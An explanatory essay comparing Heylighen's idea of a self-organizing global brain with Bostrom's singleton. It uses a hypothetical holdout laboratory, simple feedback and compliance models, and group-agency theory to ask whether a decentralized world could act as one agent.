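# A Self-Organizing Global Brain or a Singleton: Two Pictures of a Unified World

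## Where the two ideas come from

The global brain and the singleton are two pictures of a world that acts as one. A global brain is the intelligence that some theorists expect to emerge, with no controller, from all the people and machines the internet connects. The idea owes most to cybernetics, the study of communication and control in complex systems, and its best-known advocate today is Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 while writing about threats to human survival.

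One of Bostrom's cases shows how much the two pictures can differ. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. In this scenario, self-copying machines that could destroy the biosphere are now much easier to build than any defense against them. Designs for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are only a few steps behind. The world has to restrict the technology until defenses exist, and most governments agree, but a few refuse. Bans in most countries add little safety if the rest carry on, and Bostrom added that strategic bargaining can make it infeasible to pay off the holdouts, even when everybody would gain from a treaty.

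Today's world is multipolar, with several independent top powers and no agency above them. In such a world, Bostrom saw only a rough remedy, in which a powerful state or coalition presses holdouts to accept controls and uses force if persuasion fails. A singleton would have no such holdouts, because one agency, perhaps a world parliament or a dictator, would make the decision and have the power to enforce it everywhere.

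In a global brain nobody would decide in that sense. In a 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, Heylighen told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a global brain would respond to a problem by suggesting a range of approaches. It would broadcast the most urgent problems, such as an emerging pandemic, to all its parts at once. In the case of the assembler, the warning would reach every laboratory, ministry and supplier, along with proposals for what each could do. Some would stop work, others would refuse to sell parts, and each response would change the situation that the next party faced. Any halt would be the sum of these reactions. This is self-organization, order that arises from local interactions among parts without a plan or a director. The worry is that a laboratory could read the warning and carry on, because the proposals would not be binding.

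### The global brain

*Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen's review of the idea's history, sorts its many precursors into three groups. Organicism treats society or the planet as a living system, encyclopedism aims at a universal store of knowledge, and emergentism expects a higher level of consciousness to arise from humanity as a whole. Heylighen has a stake in this history, and his review ends by presenting his own theory as the remedy for the weaknesses of the others. His classification is still useful because each group contributed something to the global brain idea and had a weakness that later versions had to address.

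Organicism, the view of society as an organism, is the oldest source of the global brain idea. Heylighen traced it to Aristotle, and in the nineteenth century the British philosopher Herbert Spencer made it the basis of a sociology. Spencer compared a society to an animal because both become more complex as they grow, and their parts come to depend on one another. The modern term for this is a superorganism, a living system whose parts are themselves organisms, such as an ant colony. But Spencer thought the comparison failed for consciousness, which is concentrated in one small part of an animal's body but spread through all the members of a society. He thought government and democratic institutions were the closest thing a society had to a nervous system. Heylighen argues that Spencer saw nothing like a brain in society because he had no concept of a global information network.

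Sociologists later dropped the comparison, for political reasons as much as scientific ones. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa is supposed to have calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands must not rise against the other organs, or the whole body would die. Anyone who defends an existing order can use that argument. Marxists objected that it hid the conflicts within society, and free-market economists objected that it reduced individuals to cells. Heylighen accepted much of this criticism, writing that organicists ignored conflict and competition and so tended to favor the status quo.

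Encyclopedists began with a practical complaint that the world's knowledge was scattered where nobody could use it, and the novelist H. G. Wells made this complaint most forcefully. In *World Brain*, a collection of lectures and essays, Wells (1938) argued that the peacemakers of 1919 had used only a very small fraction of the political and economic wisdom people already had. He proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia with standing editorial boards. Every university and research institution would contribute to it, and its staff would revise it continually. It could be a network that would "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically".

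Wells rejected dictators. He also rejected rule by an elite of scientists, because he thought specialists were no better than office clerks at running everyday affairs. Yet he hoped the encyclopaedia would grow from a reference work into an authority "sufficient to control and direct our collective life". In the same lecture he said he was sure that a federal world state would come, with common control of communications, money and natural resources. Wells therefore held something close to both the global brain and the singleton before either idea had its present name, and he saw no tension between them. His world brain had editors, unlike a system without a controller.

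In 1935, the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet imagined that anyone might one day call up any passage on a personal screen from an armchair. Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web made this possible in 1991. Wikipedia followed in 2001 and had more than three million articles in English by 2010. Heylighen judged that Wikipedia came close to the world memory Otlet and Wells had wanted, but was still far from an active, autonomous global brain. He criticized the encyclopedists for relying too much on rational planning and underestimating how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context.

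The emergentists asked what would happen to minds once they were closely connected. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, gave the best-known answer in his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*. He described a layer of thinking substance that had grown up around the Earth, outside and above the layer of living things, and called it the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. Its memory was the tradition, schools and libraries that humans pass on outside their genes. Its nerves were radio, television and the new electronic computers. He called the whole a "Brain of brains", but distinguished it from an ordinary brain because each member of the noosphere is a center of reflection in its own right, while nerve cells do not think.

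Teilhard de Chardin thought this larger brain had not yet developed a center of superhuman consciousness, one that would relate to human thought as the "I" relates to the cells of the brain. But he did not think the process could stop there. He believed humanity would reach its balance only when such a center formed, which might take several million years. He expected political union much sooner. Two great blocs still faced each other in 1947, and he thought they would inevitably merge in one way or another.

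The phrase "global brain" dates from 1982, when the British writer Peter Russell published *The Awakening Earth*, which his website now offers as *The Global Brain*. Russell, who had studied physics and psychology, argued that widespread inner awakening, helped by practices such as meditation, could lead humanity to function as a single social superorganism. He and, later, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued from numbers. They reasoned that a brain has about ten billion neurons, that the world would soon have about ten billion people, and that a system with that many well-connected parts might pass to a new level of organization. Heylighen dismissed this as a coarse analogy and suspected the emergentists of wishful thinking. The usual estimate for the brain had since risen to 100 billion neurons, so the two numbers no longer matched, and in any case a count of parts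 does not explain how or why they would start to work together.

They lacked a mechanism, so Heylighen turned to the work of Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American physicist and computer scientist. Turchin's book *The Phenomenon of Science* took shape in Russia in the 1960s. Soviet reviewers liked it but the publishers rejected it, according to Principia Cybernetica's page on the book, and it came out in the United States in 1977. Its central idea is the metasystem transition, in which separate systems are joined under a new, higher level of control. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn describe it as uniting copies of a system S, possibly with variations, in a new system S′ that also contains a mechanism for controlling the copies' behavior and production. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its highest activity is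 the control of what was the highest activity in S. Turchin saw all of evolution as a series of these transitions: control of position is movement, control of movement is the simple reflex, and so on up to human thinking and then culture, which he defined as the control of thinking. He expected the next transition to integrate people into a global superbeing through direct connections between their nervous systems.

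The word "control" in that definition is awkward for anyone who wants a global brain with no controller. But Turchin and Joslyn's main example, the first many-celled organisms, suggests that control can exist without a part that does the controlling. At first, control meant only holding the cells together, which the laws of nature did without any separate organ. The idea of a global brain with no controller depends on this reading of the word. However, the same example also lends support to the idea of a controller, because animals later developed nervous systems and brains.

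Heylighen's Brussels group grew out of this work. Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen ran the Principia Cybernetica Project, which began in 1989 and aimed to build a shared body of philosophy over the internet. In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a mailing list whose members included Turchin, Russell and Mayer-Kress. The group held its first workshop in Brussels in 2001. As Goertzel recalled in H+ Magazine, some participants thought the global brain already existed, while others thought it would exist only after a dramatic change. They also disagreed on whether it would arise spontaneously or have to be engineered. Heylighen placed himself in the middle on both points. His definition was firmer on control, the point that matters most for a comparison with Bostrom: "No individual, organization or machine is in control of this system."

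The group later gained a Global Brain Institute, with money from the Yuri Milner Foundation, according to *Global brain and the future information society*, published by the Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA), Heylighen's research center in Brussels. Vidal (2021), one of the group's members, compared the whole of Teilhard's 1947 essay with current science in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*. In February 2026, Heylighen published an essay through ProSocial World on how cooperation emerges from interactions that reinforce one another.

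### The singleton

The idea of a singleton is much newer, and it began as one step in an argument about evolution. Bostrom's 2002 paper was about existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Most of the dangers it covers are sudden, but an appendix describes a slow one.

Human evolution is slow because human generations are long. Machine intelligences and human minds copied into computers could reproduce almost instantly, so they could evolve quickly. Nothing guarantees that this evolution would favor what people value. Bostrom imagined "hobbyists", who spend part of their resources on things they care about that bring no competitive return. Rivals who spend nothing on hobbies would own a growing share of everything and, unless property rights held almost perfectly, would drive the hobbyists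 extinct. A society could prevent this by taxing the rivals, but it would lose ground to societies that did not. The protection might therefore work only if "there is on the highest level of organization only one independent agent". Bostrom called such an organization a singleton. He offered this argument as a suggestive narrative, not a proof.

The argument requires that the agent at the top have no rivals, but it doesn't specify who or what that agent is. Bostrom's examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, an intelligence that is well disposed toward people and far above the human level in almost every field. He added that a singleton could contain many independent groups.

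Three years later, Bostrom gave the idea its own short paper, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which appeared in a journal in 2006. In it he wrote up what he called informal remarks from 2002, most likely that appendix. He wanted one term for a very mixed set of arrangements that can all solve global coordination problems, which many independent powers may be unable to solve even when all of them would gain from a solution. Besides runaway evolution, he listed arms races, a race to colonize space that burns up its resources, and one state or group gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. He thought a species that can solve such problems may develop very differently in the long run from one that cannot, so the distinction deserved a name. He wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral and did not present one as a goal in itself, though he thought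 it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

Part of Bostrom's evidence also appears in the global brain literature. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies, citing Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*. Heylighen cited the same book for the claim that writing, money and law had widened human cooperation step by step, up to the global level. Teilhard de Chardin had described a similar trend, from hunting groups to farming settlements to empires. If the trend is real, it supports the expectation of a more unified world, but it cannot show which kind of unity is coming because it fits both equally well.

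A global brain and a singleton may not be different kinds of unified world. Heylighen describes how a unified world would work, and Bostrom describes what would stand at the top of it, so the same world might in principle fit both descriptions. One question is therefore whether the two pictures are rivals at all. Another is how each would deal with conflicting goals, such as those of the defiant laboratory and everyone else in the assembler case. Artificial intelligence is also a technology that some governments and companies may want to restrict while others press on. The practical question is whether someone who expects a global brain should predict a different way of governing it than someone who expects a singleton.

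## How a global brain would coordinate without a controller

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) set out in detail how a society could regulate itself with nobody in charge. It started from a definition of life proposed by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, in which a living system is one that produces its own components, whether or not it has DNA or reproduces. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A cell does it through chemical processes that constantly make and recycle the molecules those processes need. Heylighen argued that society does it too, since people use artifacts to produce other people, and artifacts produce other artifacts with people's help.

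The definition of autopoiesis requires closure, meaning that a system's components must all be produced by other components of the same system. Countries, companies and families fail this test because they bring in people, goods and knowledge from outside. Heylighen concluded that only global society as a whole qualifies. Maturana and Varela would have kept the concept for biological organisms, so he had to loosen it. He allowed autopoiesis to come in degrees and dropped the requirement that a living system build its own physical boundary, since the Earth already provides one, as a borrowed shell does for a hermit crab. These changes leave a weaker claim than the word "superorganism" suggests. Heylighen wrote that the issue was how useful it is to model society as if it were an organism, and he did not insist that it strictly is one.

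A self-producing system has to keep going when harvests fail or enemies attack. Heylighen divided this work between a metabolism and a nervous system, adapting a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller. Society's metabolism processes matter and energy through mines, refineries, factories and sewers, while its nervous system processes information. Reporters and researchers act as the senses, experts and politicians interpret what they report, and the media carry the results. Libraries and schools serve as memory, and scientists find new connections. Government makes decisions alongside markets and voters, and executives put those decisions into practice.

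### Control through prices

Heylighen relied on a theory of control by the American researcher William Powers to explain how such a system pursues a goal. In Powers's model, an organism perceives a situation, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and then perceives the situation again. A thermostat follows roughly the same cycle, turning the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room has warmed up. This is a negative feedback loop because each action works against the deviation that triggered it.

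In Heylighen's model, as in Turchin and Joslyn's example of the first many-celled organisms, control doesn't require a separate part to carry it out. Feedback spread over the system's parts regulates it, which is called distributed control. Heylighen's main example was the market. He had already matched each step of Powers's loop to something in an economy in *The Economy as a Distributed, Learning Control System* (1997). Demand is the goal, supply is the perceived state, and the price reflects the gap between them. The action is producers' effort, and scarce resources are the disturbance. If a shortage pushes up the price of bread, bakers have a reason to bake more, and the extra bread brings the price down again. Demand comes from all consumers and supply from all producers, so no person or group is in control.

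A small calculation shows what makes such a loop strong. Suppose that a town wants 100 loaves a day, which is the goal *r*, and that its bakers would supply only 40 if they ignored the shortage, which is the level *d*. Let *x* be the actual supply. The gain *G* is the number of extra loaves that the bakers produce for each loaf still missing. Then

x = d + G(r − x), and therefore x = (d + Gr) / (1 + G).

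| Gain (G) | Supply when d = 40 | Remaining shortage | Supply if d falls to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| 9 | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| 99 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 99.2 |

At a gain of 1, the town ends up halfway between what it wants and what it would have had anyway (*d*). At a gain of 99, it gets almost everything it wants, even if a bad harvest halves *d*. Heylighen calls this amplification, meaning that small deviations must trigger large responses. A small shortage always remains, because without it the bakers would have no reason to bake the extra loaves.

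Heylighen's equations use two constants where this example has one. *K* measures how strongly producers respond to a shortage, and *E* measures how strongly outside conditions affect supply. He wrote that control is good when *K* is much larger than *E*. Strictly, the product of the two constants, which corresponds to *G*, must also be large, because *E* also multiplies the effect of the producers' own effort.

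In Heylighen's example, the water supply in a poor Ethiopian farming community depends mostly on rain, whatever the farmers do. Farmers in California can pump water from far away, so when they need more, the supply quickly rises. Information matters as well as machinery. A seller in a village market may get a high price because one rich customer came that day, so the price is a poor guide to how much to produce. A price on a world stock exchange is a better guide because it combines hundreds of thousands of decisions. Heylighen thought it was debatable whether a primitive economy is a control system, but he had little doubt that a developed one is.

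High gain is dangerous when responses are delayed, but the calculation assumes that everyone responds at once. Suppose the bakers set today's output according to yesterday's shortage. Each day's deviation from the level where supply would settle is then the previous day's deviation multiplied by −*G*. At a gain of 0.5, a deviation of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, and dies out. At a gain of 1.2, it becomes −12, then 14.4, and keeps growing, so the town swings between too much bread and too little. At gains of 9 or 99, which looked good in the table, the swings would grow ruinously fast.

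The bakers could prevent this by changing their output gradually. At a gain of 9, supply would reach 94 in a single day if they moved only a tenth of the way from their current output to the output the formula calls for. An engineer can design a thermostat to adjust gradually, but in a market nobody makes that choice for everyone.

Heylighen recognized part of this danger. In *The Global Superorganism* he described cheaper transport and communication as a loss of friction, which lets producers respond faster and correct shortages sooner. He suggested that this might explain the low inflation and surprisingly stable growth of the "new economy". But he also warned that less friction speeds up self-reinforcing processes such as speculation, where buying triggers more buying. The paper appeared in March 2007, the year before the financial collapse, which Heylighen later cited in *Towards an Intelligent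 Network for Matching Offer and Demand* as a case of damage spreading through a network faster than anyone could contain it. He had expected instability to create pressure for new forms of regulation. It may well do so, but the regulation might still come too late.

Powers would not have applied his theory to societies, which he considered essentially different from individual organisms. One reason to share his doubt is that a market's goal is to meet demand, which covers only what people are able and willing to pay for. Heylighen pointed out that a person with no money creates no demand, however great their need, so the loop would not respond to that person at all. A market can therefore lack a controller and still respond far more to some people than to others.

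### Traces, links and challenges

Prices coordinate only what people buy and sell, so a global brain would need methods that work more widely. In the conversation *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist Wilson discussed two such methods. An agent can leave a message where any other agent may find it, much as a gland releases a hormone into the blood. Or it can send the message to particular agents, as a neuron does, through connections that grow stronger when the message proves useful.

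Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as messages left for anyone to find. In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, Heylighen (2016) credited the concept to the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who introduced it in 1959 to explain how insects can work together without planning or direct interaction. In Heylighen's account of the standard example, a termite picks up a grain of soil and drops it where similar grains have already piled up. The growing pile attracts more soil and can become a mound several meters high with its own ventilation, although no termite has a plan of it.

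In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen applied to the web a distinction between traces that rank existing options and traces that prompt something new. Ants that find food leave scent on their way back to the nest, and the scent draws other ants, which add to it, so the strongest trails tend to lead to the best food sources. On Wikipedia, an incomplete article prompts a reader to add a paragraph, and a mistake in that paragraph prompts another reader to correct it. The site stores every earlier version, so anyone can undo damage. Most of an article's contributors never meet or exchange messages.

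A commentary on Athabasca University's website, *challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*, disputes the Wikipedia example. It argues that termites follow local rules, while editors have a purpose and think about the whole page, like a homeowner planning an extension. The dispute is partly about terminology, since editors respond to what others have left behind whether or not they also plan. The commentary's point about open-source software is more damaging. Heylighen had used such software as an example of self-organization, but a very small number of people tightly control the development of Linux, its best-known case. Thousands of programmers can contribute to a shared project while a few people decide which contributions stay.

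The brain-like method depends on strengthening useful links. In the brain, connections grow stronger between neurons that are active in quick succession. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed the same rule for web pages. If many people read page B soon after page A, the link from A to B should become stronger, while links that few people use should weaken and perhaps disappear. A program could then start from several pages and follow the strongest links to others relevant to the same problem. When they gave a small prototype the words "building", "work" and "paper", it returned "office" as the most relevant concept.

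Heylighen saw a related process in PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It treats a page as authoritative if other authoritative pages link to it. Because each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, the scores are calculated repeatedly until they settle. In a simplified version with three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page starts with a third of the total score and repeatedly passes its score on, divided equally among its links. The scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores twice as high because C passes its whole score to A, while B receives only half of A's.

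A single ranking reflects an average opinion, which may be of little use to someone with unusual tastes. Collaborative filtering instead records what many users like, finds those whose preferences resemble a given user's, and recommends what they liked. Heylighen thought that this method and PageRank could help a network estimate the value of things that have no price, such as ideas or friendships.

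Both methods draw on choices made by millions of people, but whoever runs the service chooses the formula that turns those choices into a recommendation. Heylighen later discussed a related problem with commercial platforms such as Uber, Facebook and Airbnb, which had become new middlemen that keep part of the profit from better coordination and try to stop users from moving elsewhere. He expected an open, universal protocol to absorb or replace them, as the internet had done with the separate computer networks of the 1980s. That precedent supports his prediction, but he also noted that the platforms resist attempts to make their systems work together.

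In this later work, "challenges" pass through the network. A challenge is a situation that calls for action because it contains a problem or an opportunity. A person, organization or machine deals with the part that suits its abilities, and the rest moves on to others with different skills. Heylighen followed one problem as it passed between agents, whereas studies of problem-solving usually follow one agent as it explores possible solutions.

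His example was a host who wants live piano music at a party. Software breaks the request down into a pianist and a piano. It finds a pianist who lives two blocks away and has friends among the guests. One guest has a piano to lend, but it has to be moved. Another guest offers a truck, provided that someone helps with the lifting. Someone volunteers, and the party goes ahead without anyone having paid. Goertzel had proposed the underlying system, an "offer network" that matches what people offer with what they need without using money. *The offer network protocol* (Heylighen, 2016) supplied mathematical foundations and a roadmap for it.

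Such a network would need a precise shared vocabulary for anything anyone on Earth might offer or request, and Heylighen thought the network would probably take several decades to reach the necessary scale. The party is also an easy case because everyone is willing to help, unlike the defiant laboratory in the assembler case.

### Why the parts should be free

Heylighen's strongest argument for leaving decisions to the parts is based on the law of requisite variety, formulated by the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Under this law, a controller needs responses at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. If twelve faults each need a different repair, a mechanic who knows only four repairs cannot fix them all.

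A central manager soon has too many possible situations to plan for. If a hospital has ten departments, and each can be in ten states that call for different responses, a director would need ten billion plans to cover every combination. If each department looks after itself, it needs only ten responses, and the director can concentrate on results.

Heylighen used hospital cleaning as his example. Managers have to say which rooms need cleaning and to what standard, but they can leave the method to the cleaners. They can even hire an outside firm that works for many hospitals and is subordinate to none. He connected this with a law proposed by the systems theorist Arvid Aulin, that a system needs fewer levels of supervision as its parts become better at regulating themselves. Heylighen therefore expected cheaper communication and better technology to flatten hierarchies throughout society.

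He argued for diversity on the same grounds. A society whose members all think alike has fewer responses to draw on when something unexpected happens. Even an ant colony finds food most efficiently when some ants regularly leave the established trails. Critics feared that a superorganism would turn people into obedient cells. He replied that a society of such people would be bad at controlling its environment, so a successful superorganism should encourage individuals to develop freely and choose their own paths.

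Ashby's law rules out only a director who plans for every detail. It still allows a director who sets standards and checks results. The hospital calculation also depends on the departments having separate problems. If the cleaners switch to a disinfectant that damages surgical equipment, somebody has to consider both departments together, even though each may be doing its own job well.

The argument also rests on freedom's usefulness to the whole. A society that valued freedom only for this reason would have no objection to restricting people where their independence did not improve its performance. Because the law concerns capacity, the case for autonomy would weaken if a central system could handle as much variety as all the parts combined.

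### What central control is still for

Heylighen thought centralization was sometimes an advantage. A cell keeps the information that controls it in one physical place, its DNA, so a small change there can produce a new form of organization for evolution to test. He thought a cell whose control was spread over all its molecules would be less likely to evolve a complex organization, even though it might seem more flexible.

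This concession does little to weaken the case for a global brain. DNA stores instructions, but nearly every cell in a body has its own copy, so having it gives no cell control over the others. A technical standard or shared rules could work similarly in a society, at least once people had agreed on them.

Heylighen made a much larger concession on government. Markets can produce speculative bubbles, and buyers and sellers don't have to account for the cost of pollution to others. Heylighen argued that replacing individual producers or consumers would not fix these faults, because the market reacts as a whole. He said only an outside system can steer it, through regulations, taxes or subsidies that apply to everyone. He added that voters can replace a government that works badly but not the global market.

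In his 1997 paper, Heylighen advised governments to do this steering by influencing demand, which is the goal of the loop, and to leave production to the market. In the bread example, a tax that cut demand from 100 loaves to 80 would bring supply down from 94 to 76 at a gain of 9, without any official telling bakers how much to bake. He called this second-order control, because it sets the goal of another control system, and described the result as a metasystem. In Turchin's terms, government then stands one level above the market. Heylighen wondered whether this higher level could be distributed too, and mentioned pollution permits that firms buy and sell. But somebody still has to decide how many permits to issue and catch the firms that pollute without one.

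Heylighen saw the same need at the world level. He wrote that dangers such as international crime, money laundering and competition that erodes wages and taxes "can only be solved by the creation of global control mechanisms". He had in mind cross-border police agencies, rules for bank transfers and minimum social standards, and he pointed to the growing importance of bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. He concluded that society's control system has both centralized and distributed components.

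The claim that a global brain has no controller is therefore true only in a limited sense. Nobody would direct all its parts, and people and machines would make most decisions in response to local conditions. But some institutions would set the rules for everyone else and would need the power to enforce them. That is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's earlier definition, unless "control" there means control of everything.

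In later work, Heylighen tried to do without this remaining center. He proposed that an offer network could keep a reputation score for every person and organization. Those who helped provide clean air or peace would gain reputation, while those who did harm would lose it and find it harder to get what they wanted from others. The network would calculate the scores much as PageRank does, giving more weight to ratings from those with good reputations already.

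Governments and United Nations bodies would receive scores like everyone else, and none would remain as an independent judge of what is good for society. Heylighen expected this system to be more balanced and harder to corrupt than a central authority. It could also deal with global harms that national governments neglect. However, he thought a government might still have to collect taxes at first to supply the network with free basic goods.

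A low score would restrain only those who need something from the rest of the network, so a well-stocked laboratory could ignore it. The weighting could also entrench an early majority, since people with good reputations would have the most say over who else gained a good reputation.

Heylighen defended government partly because it is a separate part that people can replace, which raises a further difficulty for a reputation system. If nobody could replace the system, it would have the same defect he found in the market. If some group could rewrite its formula, people could correct the system's mistakes, but that group would have a power that no other part of the network had. The stakes would be high because Heylighen expected the internet to develop into a "mediator" that would direct and "eventually control" its users' interactions.

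## What a singleton is, and whether a global brain could be one

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, to describe a world order with one agency at the top. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could also effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

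Whether an agency has these powers depends on who else is within reach. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies nearby. Two agencies in distant parts of the universe could both be singletons if neither could ever affect the other. A singleton can therefore be any size, as long as it has no rival. The United Nations isn't a singleton, even though almost every country is a member, because it cannot tax the world's citizens and its stronger members can defy it.

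Bostrom grouped singletons together because they can all solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But a singleton might not solve them, or might do so without benefiting anyone else, as a dictator would by ending an arms race and keeping all the weapons.

### Singletons with and without a ruler

In most of Bostrom's examples, it is fairly clear who or what makes the decisions at the top. The examples include a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

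Bostrom also described two singletons that have no ruler. One would form if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. He counted the shared values, together with everyone who held them, as an "agency" in his broad sense of the word.

The other would form through the spread of a self-enforcing moral code. Its followers might agree to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once the code had enough followers and they could tell who was complying, outsiders might find it in their interest to join. Bostrom counted this as a singleton only if the code was prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society".

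Even a singleton with a ruler "need not be monolithic", in Bostrom's words. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose its goals. He thought it a mistake to assume that every singleton would be rigid, inefficient and inclined to micromanage, like a large bureaucracy. He also suggested that wider use of cryptography might hinder singletons that rely on strong centralized control, which implies that some would not.

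Bostrom and his correspondents were using the word "singleton" on a mailing list in 1998, four years before it appeared in his paper on existential risk. One correspondent predicted that if everyone's intelligence rose at exactly the same pace, people would probably coalesce into a singleton indistinguishable from one that a superintelligent AI would produce. Bostrom replied that this could easily happen even if the pace differed from person to person. This passing remark suggests that he never thought a singleton had to begin with one mind or one state defeating the rest.

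### The argument that the two pictures overlap

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen predicted a global consensus about values and standards. He also expected countries to harmonize their rules so that goods, people and information could move as freely as possible. If people everywhere shared the same values, followed the same rules and acted together on them, they would be much like the singletons Bostrom describes that have no ruler. A mature global brain could then be a singleton even though nobody controlled it.

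This argument works only if the consensus comes about, is the kind of agreement Bostrom had in mind, and holds when somebody has a strong reason to defy it.

The consensus Heylighen predicted is fairly thin. He thought people in all cultures already agreed on the value of such things as health, wealth, friendship and freedom. But two people who both value wealth may each want the same piece of land, so agreeing on values is not the same as having a common goal. Heylighen guessed that most of the developments he predicted would happen within 10 to 20 years, or by 2027 at the latest. Governments still disagree about capital punishment, his own example of a dispute over values.

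His harmonized rules are mainly standards for exchanging goods, services and information, and he expected them to constrain people less than national laws do. He compared them to a traffic code, which prevents collisions without sending all the drivers to the same place. Bostrom's definition would cover a worldwide agreement on goals, but not one on which side of the road to drive on, because that would not produce goal-oriented behavior by the world as a whole.

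A determined holdout creates a further problem. Heylighen would let hermits, communes and isolated monasteries live outside the system, as long as they did not harm or endanger the people inside it. The defiant laboratory in the assembler case clearly fails that condition, so somebody would have to stop it.

Followers of a self-enforcing code could try to do so by withholding favors. A simple model shows how far this would get them. Let *B* be the value to the laboratory of good terms with the whole world, *p* the share of the world that follows the code, and *q* the chance that followers detect a violation. If the laboratory would gain *g* by violating the code, it has a reason to comply only when its expected loss is larger:

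qpB > g, and therefore p > g / (qB).

| Situation | Gain from violation (g) | Value of good terms (B) | Chance of detection (q) | Share of followers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temptation | 30 | 100 | 0.6 | More than 50% |
| Larger prize | 80 | 100 | 0.6 | Impossible |
| Larger prize, perfect detection | 80 | 100 | 1 | More than 80% |
| Self-sufficient laboratory | 30 | 40 | 0.6 | Impossible |

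If the temptation is ordinary, the code can spread by itself once more than half the world follows it, since each new follower increases what a violator stands to lose. If the prize is larger, even unanimous disapproval is not enough unless monitoring improves. If *g* is greater than *B*, no amount of monitoring will help. A laboratory that expected an assembler to give it power over everyone else would be in that position, so withholding favors is least effective against the project that most needs to be stopped.

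Exclusion has worked poorly in one of Heylighen's own examples, North Korea, where isolation made the country poorer but did not prevent it from building a nuclear bomb. Heylighen described North Korea as a country that had cut itself off and was falling behind, and he thought such backwardness would give a regime a growing incentive to change its policies. North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, five months before his paper appeared.

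If exclusion does not deter a laboratory, stopping it takes force. Heylighen allowed for force when he described the police, the courts and the army as society's immune system, which acts against both foreign enemies and internal renegades. He also noted that the immune system is spread throughout the body and has no single organ. So the police forces of many countries could perhaps enforce a worldwide ban by each applying the same rules at home.

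That would work wherever the local government supported the ban. In the assembler case, however, a few governments refuse the ban, and one of them may be protecting the laboratory. Other countries would have to confront that government, and each would prefer that another country bear the cost and danger. They could solve this by agreeing in advance on who would act, who would pay and who would decide that a violation had occurred. But an organization that could settle those questions and reliably enforce its decisions on any country could also prevent threats to its own supremacy. A global brain could therefore be a singleton, but only if it acquired a means of enforcement, which shared values and good communication do not supply by themselves.

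### Where decisions are made, and whether the whole acts as one

The contrast between a global brain and a singleton combines two separate questions. One is where people and machines make decisions, and the other is whether anything at the top acts as a single agent. In a federal country, towns and provinces may make most decisions, yet the country can still go to war as one. In a civil war, two generals may each rule their own territory by decree, while the country as a whole cannot act.

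In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for a collective to be an agent. List restated them in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit consider these three conditions necessary and jointly sufficient, so on their view a group agent needs no consciousness or feelings.

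A car company can meet these conditions. Its forecasts represent future demand, its targets represent the profit it seeks, and it builds a factory because of both. Its managers may disagree bitterly about the factory, but List argued that this does not count against group agency as long as an observer still has to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. Economists explain firms this way, and scholars of international relations often modeled the United States and the Soviet Union as two strategic players.

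People can work together without forming a group agent in List's sense. He gave the examples of striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide something for the whole village. They may share intentions and benefit from one another's efforts, but the agents are still the individual people. This raises a difficulty for Bostrom's singleton of shared values. If everyone on Earth held the same values and acted on them, an observer might be able to explain everything that happened from the values of individuals, with no need for an agent above them. On List's account, that world would then have no group agent, though Bostrom would call it a singleton. He can do so consistently because he said that he was using "agency" broadly.

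The difference would matter as soon as something unforeseen happened. Suppose two laboratories both want humanity to survive but disagree about whether a new machine is safe. If they belong to a group agent, the group has a procedure for settling the question, and both have to act on the answer. If they only share values, each may act on its own judgment, and one may switch the machine on. The group's procedure needs care, because majority votes on related questions can contradict one another.

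In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) argued that a crowd becomes an agent through an organizational structure, meaning all the rules, procedures and conventions through which people coordinate their decisions and actions. Strangers in a subway carriage have no such structure, though they could create one. For humanity to be a demos, a people that could govern itself democratically, they argued that it must at least be capable of being organized as a state-like agent.

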